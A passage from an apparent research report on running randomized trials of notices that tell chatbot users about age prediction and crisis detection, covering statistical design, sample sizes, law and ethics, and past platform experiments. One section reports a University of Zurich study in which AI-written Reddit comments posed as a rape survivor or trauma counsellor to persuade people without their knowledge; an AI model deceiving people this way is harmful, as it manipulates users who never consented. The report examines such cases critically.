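Comparing retry rates only among the users flagged in each arm can reverse the result for general and signal notices. Suppose that under the current wording the detector flags 800 of 1,000 true cases, and 136 of those users (17%) then try to undo the switch. In the signal arm, 100 of those 136 learn enough to avoid the flag. The detector flags the other 700, of whom 36 (about 5%) retry. The notice seems to have cut the retry rate by 12 points, even though it helped 100 people evade detection.

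The flagged users in the two arms are no longer comparable, because the notice influenced who was flagged. *Multi-Experiment Analysis* (2026) states a similar requirement for overlapping online experiments, called "arm-trigger invariance", which means that no experiment's assignment may change whether users trigger into another. *Zero to Hero* (2021) describes the same issue through principal stratification, which sorts people by what would happen to them under each condition. Here there are four types of user: those the detector would flag with or without the notice, only without it, only with it, and never. Random assignment balances the four types across the arms as a whole, but the flagged users in each arm are a different mix of types.

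Researchers therefore need to analyze everyone the company assigned to the general and signal arms, whether flagged or not. For the switch notice, they can compare only flagged users if the comparison group reads the same general notice at the start. Users in those two arms see the same thing until the first mode switch, so those flagged for the first time should be alike in both arms, and researchers can compare what they do next. This doesn't hold for later flags, because the first message may have changed who gets flagged again.

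Researchers can test part of this assumption by checking whether the detector flags the same share of users for the first time in both arms. A clear difference would show that something had gone wrong. For example, users who received a switch notice may have told others about it. Equal shares wouldn't prove that the groups are alike, however.

### Friends and forums

Teenagers talk to one another, and a screenshot of a signal notice can reach people in every arm of the trial. If the notice raises evasion attempts by ten percentage points among those who read it, and 30% of the comparison group learn its contents from friends, attempts in that group rise by three points and the trial measures a difference of seven instead of ten.

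A randomized trial can also underestimate the effect of a full launch because it limits how much users learn from each other. If only one user in a thousand gets the notice, nobody may start a forum thread about it. Once everyone has it, a few skilled users may work out which details help evade detection and tell the rest. A company deciding whether to publish the notice needs to account for this sharing, which a trial among scattered individuals doesn't measure.

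One solution is to give the same notice to everyone in a group that mostly talks among itself, such as all users in a town. *Network experimentation at scale* (2020) discusses such designs and warns that the estimates contain extra bias if influence crosses the boundaries between groups. To measure how much information spreads between users, a company could show the notice to nobody in some towns, 10% of users in others and 90% in the rest. Users who don't get the notice in the 90% towns have more friends who did, so if they evade more than users in towns without the notice, information is spreading.

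Assigning towns requires more users, because people in the same town resemble one another. The necessary number grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of users analysed per town and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 for no more than strangers to 1 for identical. With 150 flagged users per town and a ρ of just 0.01, the factor is 2.49. Even towns don't contain a popular video about avoiding age checks, so the trial should also record when such material appears.

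### Effects that grow or fade

Results from the first week of a trial may not predict results over the first year. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) analysed 94 Roblox users whose messages the platform's filter had blocked before, and found that they progressively refined their attempts to get around it. The study selected people with a record of violations and had no comparison group, so it is evidence that such learning happens but not of how common it is. Effects can also fade, because people pay less attention to a warning they have seen many times.

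A trial should measure the same outcomes at several points, such as after a week, a month and six months. The Nextdoor researchers followed users in their second trial for 60 days and a subsample of 40,000 for 200 days, and the results were consistent. Researchers should compare whole arms at each date rather than compare users who have seen ten switch notices with users who have seen one, because anyone who leaves or learns to evade detection after the third notice will never see a tenth.

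### How many users the trial needs

Nobody has published the share of users who retry after a mode switch, so the 17% that Deshmukh and colleagues found for repeated story prompts will have to stand in for it. Suppose the trial should be able to detect a rise from 17% to 20% when a switch notice appears. "80% power" means that the trial has an 80% chance of finding a rise of that size if it exists, and a 5% two-sided test means that it will report a difference in one case out of 20 when there is none. The number of flagged users in each arm is

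n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two retry rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% test and 0.84 from the 80% power. Filling in the rates gives

n = 7.84 × (0.1411 + 0.1600) / 0.0009 ≈ 2,600

Detecting a rise of one percentage point, from 17% to 18%, would take about 22,600 flagged users per arm, because halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the sample needed. Comparing three notices with the current wording requires three tests, which raises the chance of a false positive. Correcting for this with a stricter test raises the 2,600 users per arm to about 3,500.

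To convert flagged users into total users, the company has to know how common crises are. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. For possible signs of psychosis or mania, the figure was 0.07%. If a detector flagged everyone in the 0.15% and nobody else, 2,600 flagged users would require

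2,600 / 0.0015 ≈ 1.7 million weekly users per arm

or about seven million for four arms. Assigning towns with the factor of 2.49 would take about 17 million. For psychosis and mania, each arm would need about 3.7 million users even without that factor. OpenAI also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, but that can't be converted into users without knowing how many such messages each person sends.

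Real detectors also miss some cases and flag people who aren't in crisis. OpenAI notes that useful recall requires tolerating false positives, and when a condition is rare, even an accurate test can flag more people without it than with it. If a detector has 80% recall and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, finding 2,600 true cases requires about 2.2 million users per arm, who would also produce about 21,600 false alarms. If researchers stopped at the first 2,600 flagged users, about nine in ten wouldn't be in crisis, and the trial would mostly measure how wrongly flagged users correct the mistake.

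The 0.15% is a rough and ageing estimate. OpenAI warned in October 2025 that its figures might change materially as its methods and its users' behaviour changed, and it doesn't appear to have published a newer prevalence figure. In August 2026, NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* still used the estimate, calculating that it would mean over 1.35 million people a week if ChatGPT has 900 million users. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports that OpenAI's newer models followed safety policies in roughly 99% of responses in simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model. These more recent numbers measure how models respond to a crisis, not how often users have one. The Korea Times' account of OpenAI's first report on teenagers gives their time on ChatGPT but not the share in crisis, so nobody outside the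 company can do this calculation for teenagers alone.

Seven million users would be less than 1% of ChatGPT's weekly total, so OpenAI could run such a trial, but a small company couldn't. Even a large trial may not be sensitive enough when the outcome is rare. Grüning and Katsaros calculated that each Nextdoor trial could reliably detect effects as small as 0.02 standard deviations. In the first trial, people in the control group posted an average of 0.012 offensive comments each after enrolment, with a standard deviation of 0.403. An effect of 0.02 standard deviations is therefore roughly 0.008 comments, or two thirds of the average. Even with 100,000 people, the trial could have missed a large relative change in offensive commenting.

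### How much lost recall is acceptable

For the same reason, a finding of "no significant difference" would be weak evidence that a notice is safe. A small trial can produce that result even when the notice is very harmful. Before the trial, the company should instead set a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss of recall it would accept. A notice passes only if the whole 95% interval for the loss lies below the margin.

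With a margin of three points and recall of 80% under the current wording, a trial would need about 2,800 independently confirmed true cases per arm to have an 80% chance of passing a notice that does no harm. Three invented results of that size show how the rule works:

| Recall with the notice | Loss | 95% interval for the loss | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79.5% | 0.5 points | −1.6 to 2.6 | Passes |
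| 78% | 2 points | −0.1 to 4.1 | Undecided |
| 74% | 6 points | 3.8 to 8.2 | Fails |

An ordinary test would report the middle result as no significant difference. A company in favour of disclosure could present that as reassurance, although a loss of four points is still plausible. A company that prefers secrecy can misuse the margin by setting it too small. With a margin of one point, the same trial would need about 25,000 confirmed cases per arm, and almost any affordable trial would fail to rule out a loss larger than the margin.

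Choosing the margin means deciding how many corrected errors would justify one more missed case. Suppose a million accounts claim to belong to adults, but 50,000 of them belong to minors, and the detector has wrongly put 30,000 adults in teen mode. If a switch notice lowers recall by two points and lets 6,000 more adults out of teen mode, the detector misses 1,000 more minors, and six errors are corrected for each of them. If recall falls by 4.1 points, the upper end of the interval, the detector misses 2,050 more minors, and about three errors are corrected for each.

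Whether to accept the notice depends on how many adults left in teen mode would be as bad as one minor left unprotected. Someone who says two would accept the notice on either figure, and someone who says ten would reject it on both. At four, the trial would have to be larger to give an answer. This exchange rate is a value judgement, so the company should fix and publish it before seeing any results, preferably with clinicians, parents and teenagers involved. It should also set a weight for withdrawal, because a teenager who stops using a chatbot may be no worse off, or may have lost the only place where she talked about how she felt.

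For crisis detection, a single exchange rate isn't enough, because missing someone in immediate danger is far more serious than missing someone with a passing dark thought. The trial should have a separate, stricter margin for the gravest cases, but these are rarer, so it would need a larger sample. Even the same three-point margin would require 2,800 such cases per arm. If one crisis in ten involves immediate danger, that means observing 28,000 crises per arm. At OpenAI's rate of 0.15%, each arm would need nearly 19 million weekly users, or about 75 million in all.

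## Ethical and legal limits on experimenting with vulnerable users

A trial of notices can't recruit people in the usual way, by finding those who are eligible, explaining the study and asking them to take part. The eligible people are users whom a detector has classified as under 18 or in crisis, and many of them don't know they've been classified. An honest explanation would have to mention that the chatbot estimates ages or looks for distress, which is the information the trial is meant to give only to some groups. If the company invited only the users it had flagged, the invitation would act as a switch notice.

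A consent form can change the results by itself, as the warning about telling parents did in Lothen-Kline and colleagues' study. A trial that used such a form would warn every group before the experiment began.

Asking parents for consent is harder still, because a request to enrol a child in a study of suicidal users in effect gives the parent the alert that many teenagers fear. For age prediction, the most important participants are minors who have told the company they are adults, so the company has no parent to ask and can't treat the user's own agreement as an adult's. Someone in acute distress may also be unable to weigh up a consent form.

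As a compromise, the company could ask all users in advance whether it may test different explanations of its safety features on them, and give the details afterwards. This keeps the groups comparable, but most people ignore such requests. If 5% agreed, a trial that needs seven million users would have to invite 140 million. Those who agreed would probably also be unusually trusting. Explaining afterwards is also risky, because a message telling a teenager that the system had flagged her as suicidal could appear on a tablet she shares with her family. Sending every participant the same general summary would avoid this.

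### US rules for research with children

In the United States, Subpart D of 45 CFR 46 contains the federal rules for research with children. An institutional review board (IRB), the committee that approves research with people, must place each study in one of four categories. According to the US Department of Health and Human Services, all four require parental permission and the child's own agreement, or assent.

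| Section | Kind of study | Further condition |
|---|---|---|
| 404 | No more than minimal risk | None |
| 405 | More than minimal risk, but the child may benefit directly | The benefit has to justify the risk and compare well with the alternatives |
| 406 | Slightly more than minimal risk and no direct benefit | The study is likely to produce general knowledge about the child's disorder or condition |
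| 407 | Any other study | The Secretary of HHS has to approve it |

Minimal risk means the likely harm is no greater than in daily life or a routine examination. A truthful list of age-prediction signals, like the one OpenAI already publishes, would probably qualify. A notice that might lead a suicidal 15-year-old to hide her plans is harder to classify. It could fall under section 405 if researchers had good reason to expect that it would also help her, for instance by correcting an exaggerated fear of what the company does. Section 406 looks unsuitable because hiding suicidal intent would increase her risk more than slightly. If neither section fits, the study would need the Secretary's approval.

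An IRB can waive parental permission in two ways. The general waiver covers only minimal-risk research that couldn't practicably be done without it, so it might be available for the age notice but not for the crisis notice. The second waiver, described in the US National Institutes of Health's *Research Involving Children*, is for groups in which parental permission isn't a reasonable way to protect the child, such as neglected or abused children. Researchers have to substitute another protection. A teenager who tells a chatbot about violence at home would fall into such a group, and an independent clinician could take over the parent's role. It would be hard to extend this waiver to every 16-year-old who lied about her age.

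These rules often don't bind a company that tests its own product. The rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2017) covers research that HHS "will conduct or fund", and MIT Technology Review (2014) noted that review boards mainly reviewed federally funded studies. A company that pays for its own trial may still need approval if it works with a university or if state law requires it. Maryland, for example, applies the federal rules to research with people regardless of who funds it. But companies can also argue that a product test isn't research. *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale* notes that in medicine, evaluating a minor change to usual care may count as quality improvement rather than research, even if people are randomised.

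So a chatbot company could run, on its own authority, a trial for which a federally funded university might need a cabinet secretary's signature.

### European rules on profiling minors

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to private companies as well as universities, whoever pays for the study. It treats predicting someone's age from their behaviour as profiling. The company has to tell users why it processes their data and on what legal basis. If the information is meant for children, it has to be in language they can understand. A company therefore has to give users in the EU at least a general notice.

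Users have stronger rights when a fully automated decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them, and can ask for meaningful information about the logic behind it. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a case about credit scoring, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that companies must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied to the person's data, but don't have to hand over the algorithm. A chatbot user who asked for this explanation would learn at least as much as they would from a signal notice.

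It is unclear whether teen mode has effects that serious. Losing romantic role play is hardly comparable to being refused a loan, but losing an account or having the company alert one's parents might be. The GDPR's recitals, which guide its interpretation, add that automated decisions with such effects shouldn't be made about children, which poses a difficulty for a system designed to identify children in order to protect them.

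A prediction that someone is suicidal is arguably health data, which companies can process only with explicit consent or on one of a few other legal grounds. A legal ground for detecting people in crisis doesn't automatically cover experimenting on them.

Europe's child-safety and AI laws only partly cover these experiments. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give minors a high level of privacy, safety and security, but it defines platforms as services that spread users' content to the public, which may leave out private chats. The EU's AI Act requires companies to tell people when they use emotion recognition on them, but this rule applies only to systems that rely on biometric data such as faces or voices, so it doesn't cover a detector that reads text. The UK's Children's Code requires services that let parents monitor a child to give the child an obvious sign of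 that monitoring, so a trial that hid parental alerts from British teenagers would probably breach the code.

### What California already requires companies to disclose

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (SB 243, 2025) regulates companion chatbots, which it defines broadly as systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. It exempts bots used only for customer service or productivity, but it could well cover a general chatbot that people also confide in.

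| Duty under the law | Consequence for a trial |
|---|---|
| Publish details of the company's suicide and self-harm protocol on its website | No group can use a service that keeps its crisis protocol secret |
| Refer users to a crisis service when they express suicidal thoughts | Every group has to get the referral |
| Disclose that companion chatbots may not suit some minors | Every group has to be able to see this |
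| Remind users known to be minors, at least every three hours of continuing use, to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human | A user who claimed to be an adult could guess from the reminder that the company thinks otherwise |

For crisis detection, these duties rule out a true no-notice group in California. But few people read protocols on company websites, so a company could still usefully compare users who have only the web page with users who also see an explanation in the chat.

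The law doesn't require a company to tell users how it has classified them, so a trial can vary switch notices about age. The company's legal duties towards minors apply when it "knows" a user's age, but the law doesn't settle whether predicting the age counts as knowing it.

From July 2027, SB 243 requires companies to report each year how many crisis referrals they issued and to describe their protocols for detecting suicidal thoughts. They must measure those thoughts with evidence-based methods, but Daily Journal's *SB 243 new safety rules for AI companion chatbots* notes that the law gives no guidance on how. The referral counts alone won't show whether users are evading detection.

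Anyone injured by a violation of the law can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. If a trial withheld the required crisis referral from 2,600 people in crisis and each could prove an injury, the company would owe at least $2.6 million plus legal fees. New York also requires companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. Adam's Law will add duties in California from July 2027, so a company planning a long trial needs to check that every trial group will still be lawful when the trial ends.

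### Facebook's emotional contagion study

For one week in January 2012, Facebook changed how often 689,003 people saw emotional posts from their friends. In *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) report that the News Feed left out some posts with positive words for one group and some with negative words for another. Two control groups lost a similar number of posts at random. Among people who saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts then fell by about 0.1 percentage points.

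The participants didn't know about the experiment. Kramer and colleagues argued that users had consented by accepting Facebook's Data Use Policy. But the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US campaign group, pointed out in its complaint that the policy didn't mention research at the time. According to EPIC, Facebook added the word "research" four months after the experiment.

Cornell University, where two of the researchers worked, decided that its review board wasn't responsible for the experiment because Facebook had run it for internal purposes. The journal that published the study normally requires authors to follow the federal research rules. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor, Verma (2014), accepted that a private company had no obligation to follow them, but was concerned that Facebook might not have respected the principles of obtaining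 consent and letting participants opt out.

Facebook had reasonable arguments on its side. Kramer, who also apologised, said the team had wanted to check the common worry that friends' happy posts make people feel left out, according to Fortune's *Facebook legally toys with users emotions in the name of science* (2014). Lorrie Cranor, a privacy researcher, told MIT Technology Review that she didn't find the study particularly problematic, because advertising and the media manipulate emotions all the time. Facebook also chose which posts to show users both before and after the experiment.

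The tiny average effect is a weak defence, however. Each condition had about 155,000 people who posted that week. If the change had badly upset one person in a thousand, it would have harmed about 155 people per condition and hardly changed the average. The only stated requirement was that people viewed Facebook in English, so nothing suggests that the researchers left out teenagers or people with depression. A trial of crisis notices would need to look directly for serious harm to a few people.

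### Koko's tests on people seeking help

Koko is a service where people with emotional problems get short messages of support from other users. In October 2022, it let those helpers draft replies with OpenAI's language model GPT-3, then edit, send or reject them. Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users* reports that the test produced 30,000 messages for about 4,000 people and had no IRB approval.

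Accounts differ on what the recipients knew. Koko's co-founder Rob Morris wrote on Twitter in January 2023 that the messages stopped working "once people learned" a machine had helped write them. After an outcry, he told Gizmodo that "people" meant his own team, and that each message carried a line saying it was written with Koko Bot. Popular Science's *Popular youth mental health service faces backlash after experimenting with AI-chatbot advice* nevertheless reported that recipients weren't informed. John Torous, a psychiatrist, told Gizmodo that anyone who tries technology outside standard care should "overly disclose", particularly to people seeking emergency support.

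Another Koko study is even closer to a trial of crisis notices, because software selected the participants. When people aged 18 to 25 on partner platforms used words that suggested a crisis, Koko's system directed them to its chatbot. Those whose answers indicated a risk were randomly assigned either a hotline number or a one-minute exercise that ended with a safety plan and information about hotlines. Among the 374 participants, those who got the exercise reported a larger fall in hopelessness ten minutes later than those who got the hotline number.

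People in that study consented only by accepting Koko's privacy policy and terms of service, which they saw when they were already in distress. Morris argued that a further consent step would have driven many away and kept them from getting help. Stony Brook University, whose psychologists analysed the results, decided that its part in the study wasn't research on human subjects because Koko had collected the data. Arthur Caplan, a bioethicist, called the study "completely, horribly unethical".

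Morris's point about consent deserves some weight, since making a suicidal person complete a form before reaching a helpline could do more harm than the experiment. But it supports giving everyone the help first and asking for permission to use the data later. It doesn't justify the ten-minute follow-up, which is far too short to show whether someone who felt better that evening was safe a week later.

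### The University of Zurich's Reddit experiment

From late 2024 to early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments in r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. In some comments, the AI posed as a rape survivor or a trauma counsellor. For some, the researchers first used a second model to guess the recipient's age, gender, political views and other traits from past posts. In an early draft of the results, they claimed that the AI comments were several times more persuasive than those of ordinary users.

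The forum's moderators learned of the experiment only after it had ended, and told members in April 2025. They objected that the researchers had broken the forum's rule against undisclosed AI comments and manipulated people who hadn't agreed to take part. The researchers replied that they had read every comment before posting it, that the subject was important to society and that asking for consent would have made the study impossible. Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers agreed not to publish.

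Unlike Facebook's study, this one was reviewed by a university ethics committee before it began. The committee advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the forum's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. According to the moderators, the researchers also switched to personalised arguments during the experiment without going back to the committee. Review before a study starts is of little use if the researchers can ignore the advice or change the design later.

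The argument that consent would have spoiled the Zurich experiment also applies to a trial of notices. But the Zurich researchers lied to people, whereas a trial of notices can be run without telling any group anything false.

### Is a trial worse than an untested launch?

Michelle Meyer, a bioethicist and legal scholar, thinks people are too quick to condemn experiments of this kind. Meyer (2015) argued that comparing two options on people without their consent is sometimes more ethical than imposing one on everyone based on a hunch.

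*Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies, with 5,873 participants, of how people react to such experiments. In one scenario, a hospital director wants to remind doctors of safety steps that prevent infections. Participants rated the appropriateness of printing the steps on doctors' badges at 3.93 out of 5 and of hanging posters at 4.35. They rated an experiment that randomly assigned patients to one or the other at 2.74. None of the descriptions mentioned patient consent, but almost all the participants who complained about its absence had read about the experiment.

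Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, offer a simpler explanation. They conclude that people object to the worst thing an experiment might do to someone. Suppose 30% of people can't eat dairy and a different 30% are allergic to peanuts. An experiment with one dairy dessert and one peanut dessert will upset 60%, although each dessert alone would upset only 30%. When they allowed for such differences between people in seven of the nine scenarios, the experiments scored 3.48, close to the 3.44 for people's less preferred policy.

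Meyer's group responded with *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments* (Heck, Chabris and colleagues, 2020). This time the same people rated both the policies and the experiment, and many disapproved of experiments even when they approved of both policies. Mazar and colleagues later replicated the original finding but concluded from six modified versions that it doesn't generalise. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) object in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* that the modified versions changed too many things at once to support that conclusion.

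Meyer's ethical argument has to be judged separately from surveys of people's reactions. It holds only if neither option is known to be worse and neither would be objectionable if everyone got it. For age prediction, a general notice and a signal notice meet both conditions fairly well, because companies already use each of them and nobody has shown that either does serious harm.

Crisis notices are a harder case. The evidence on confidentiality warnings is mixed, so nobody can say in advance which crisis notice would do more harm. But uncertainty about the average effect doesn't make the possible harm acceptable, because a person who hides a suicide plan after reading a notice may die.

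Meyer's argument still holds strongly when a company would otherwise launch the notice untested. An estimated 1.35 million ChatGPT users a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent. If a bad notice led 5% of them to hide those signs, a full launch would affect 67,500 people in the first week. A trial group with 2,800 such users would reveal the problem after affecting about 140.

However, the company can keep its current wording while it gathers evidence in safer ways. Compared with that option, the trial adds a risk for people who haven't agreed to it. McDermott and Hatemi (2020), in *Ethics in field experimentation*, call for new standards to protect the public from such experiments. But if a clearer notice would lead more people to speak openly, every month without it leaves some of them without help. A randomised trial of crisis notices is therefore hard to justify while simulations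 or studies with consenting adults could still change the plan, but it becomes much easier to justify when those methods can no longer do so.

### Varying a notice without varying a protection

If Dietvorst and colleagues are right, a company can avoid much of the objection to such an experiment by leaving out any condition that people would find unacceptable on its own. The most important rule is that the groups may differ in what users know but not in the help they get.

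| Difference between two groups | Acceptable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Only one reads which kinds of signal the detector uses | Yes, where the law allows it | Both have the same detector and the same help |
| Only one sees a message when the chatbot changes models | Usually | The same model answers both |
| Only one sees a helpline | No | The other loses help |
| Only one can find out how to verify their age | No | Misclassified adults in the other couldn't correct the error |
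| Only one knows that a parent may receive an alert | No | Teenagers in the other might confide something under a false belief about who will hear of it |

Some messages, such as Anthropic's helpline banner, both notify users and protect them, so researchers would have to keep the helpline in every group and vary only a sentence explaining why it appeared.

Giving every group the same protections doesn't remove the risk, because the notice may lead people to evade detection. The company can reduce the harm by giving every user help that doesn't depend on detection, such as a permanent helpline link in the menu. Someone who hides her distress from the chatbot can still find the number there. The link may also slightly change users' behavior, but it does so in every group.

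### The order of studies

Researchers should begin with simulated personas and the company's existing logs, since neither exposes anyone to a new notice. Simulations can show which details would most help a determined user evade detection, and the company can remove those details from the notice before any real user reads it. The company still has to protect the privacy of the people in the logs.

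The next participants should be adults who have confirmed their ages and agreed to take part. For age prediction, researchers could borrow the Kenyan design and pay participants to look younger or older to a copy of the detector, with and without a signal notice. This wouldn't reduce any child's protection. For crisis detection, adults who have had suicidal thoughts but aren't currently in danger could read draft notices and explain what they think the company would do, with a clinician available. Their answers could reveal whether readers mistake a sentence about helplines for a threat to call the police, but not how many people in crisis would stay silent.

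Before testing anything on teenagers, the company should show its plans to a paid panel of young people who have their parents' permission to take part. The panel should include some who have been in teen mode and some who have turned to a chatbot when they were distressed. They can point out wording that sounds threatening and help decide how much evasion would be too much. A panel of 15 can't estimate how many teenagers would evade detection, and nobody should ask its members how to evade it. If the panel can't veto a group in the trial, the company may end up using the panel for publicity.

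The last step is a staged rollout of a notice that the company already intends to introduce. Choosing at random who gets it first is easy to defend, since everyone will get it unless it turns out to be harmful. Age notices should come before crisis notices, because mistakes with them are easier to undo. The first stage of a crisis notice should be small because, on the same estimate, even 0.1% of ChatGPT's users would include about 1,350 people a week who show such signs of suicidal planning. If all goes well, the company can move to 1% and then 10%, using the groups and sample sizes set out for the randomised trial.

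Some clinicians recommend openly asking patients to help compare treatments. Rethinking Clinical Trials suggests telling patients that nobody knows whether treatment A or B is better and asking whether they would help find out. A chatbot company could ask all its users for help in the same way, without naming the detectors, and let anyone opt out of such tests permanently.

### Review, stopping and publication

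Since US research rules may not require an independent review, the company would have to commit to one by contract. The review board should include clinicians, a child-protection specialist and a statistician, and the company shouldn't be able to overrule or replace them during the trial. Given what happened in Zurich, the contract should also require the board's approval for any change to the design.

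Before the trial starts, the board needs to set rules for stopping a group. Suppose recall under the current wording is 80% and the board first looks at the results when each group has 700 independently confirmed crises. It could agree to stop if recall with the notice is statistically significantly lower, which would take a loss of about 4.4 points. Repeated checks increase false alarms. With four equally spaced checks at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one significant difference is about 13% even if the notice has no effect. Researchers normally compensate by requiring stronger evidence at each check, but for harm the board might reasonably accept the extra false alarms. It should require much stronger evidence to end a trial early and declare the notice safe.

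A death or a serious suicide attempt should pause new enrolment until the board has examined the case, even though it may have nothing to do with the notice, because waiting for statistical evidence would take too long. If a clinician reading conversations to measure recall finds someone in immediate danger whom the detector missed, the company has to respond at once. Researchers can record the missed case first, so helping the person needn't distort the result.

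The company should publicly register the trial before it starts and commit to publishing the outcome whatever it is. Torous complained to Gizmodo that failed experiments in digital mental health tend to go unpublished. Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion* recounts that after the Facebook controversy, some argued that companies were still running such experiments and had only stopped talking about them. Harsh criticism of a company that publishes a careful trial could also lead companies to keep their experiments secret.

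The report can include the wording of each notice, the number of people in each group, the rates of evasion, error correction and withdrawal, and any serious harm, because none of these helps a user get past the detector. The company should withhold messages that escaped detection, the detector's thresholds and weights, and any ranking of signals by how easily people changed them. The review board and regulators should see that material in confidence. Otherwise, nobody outside the company could check whether it had withheld results that were embarrassing rather than exploitable.
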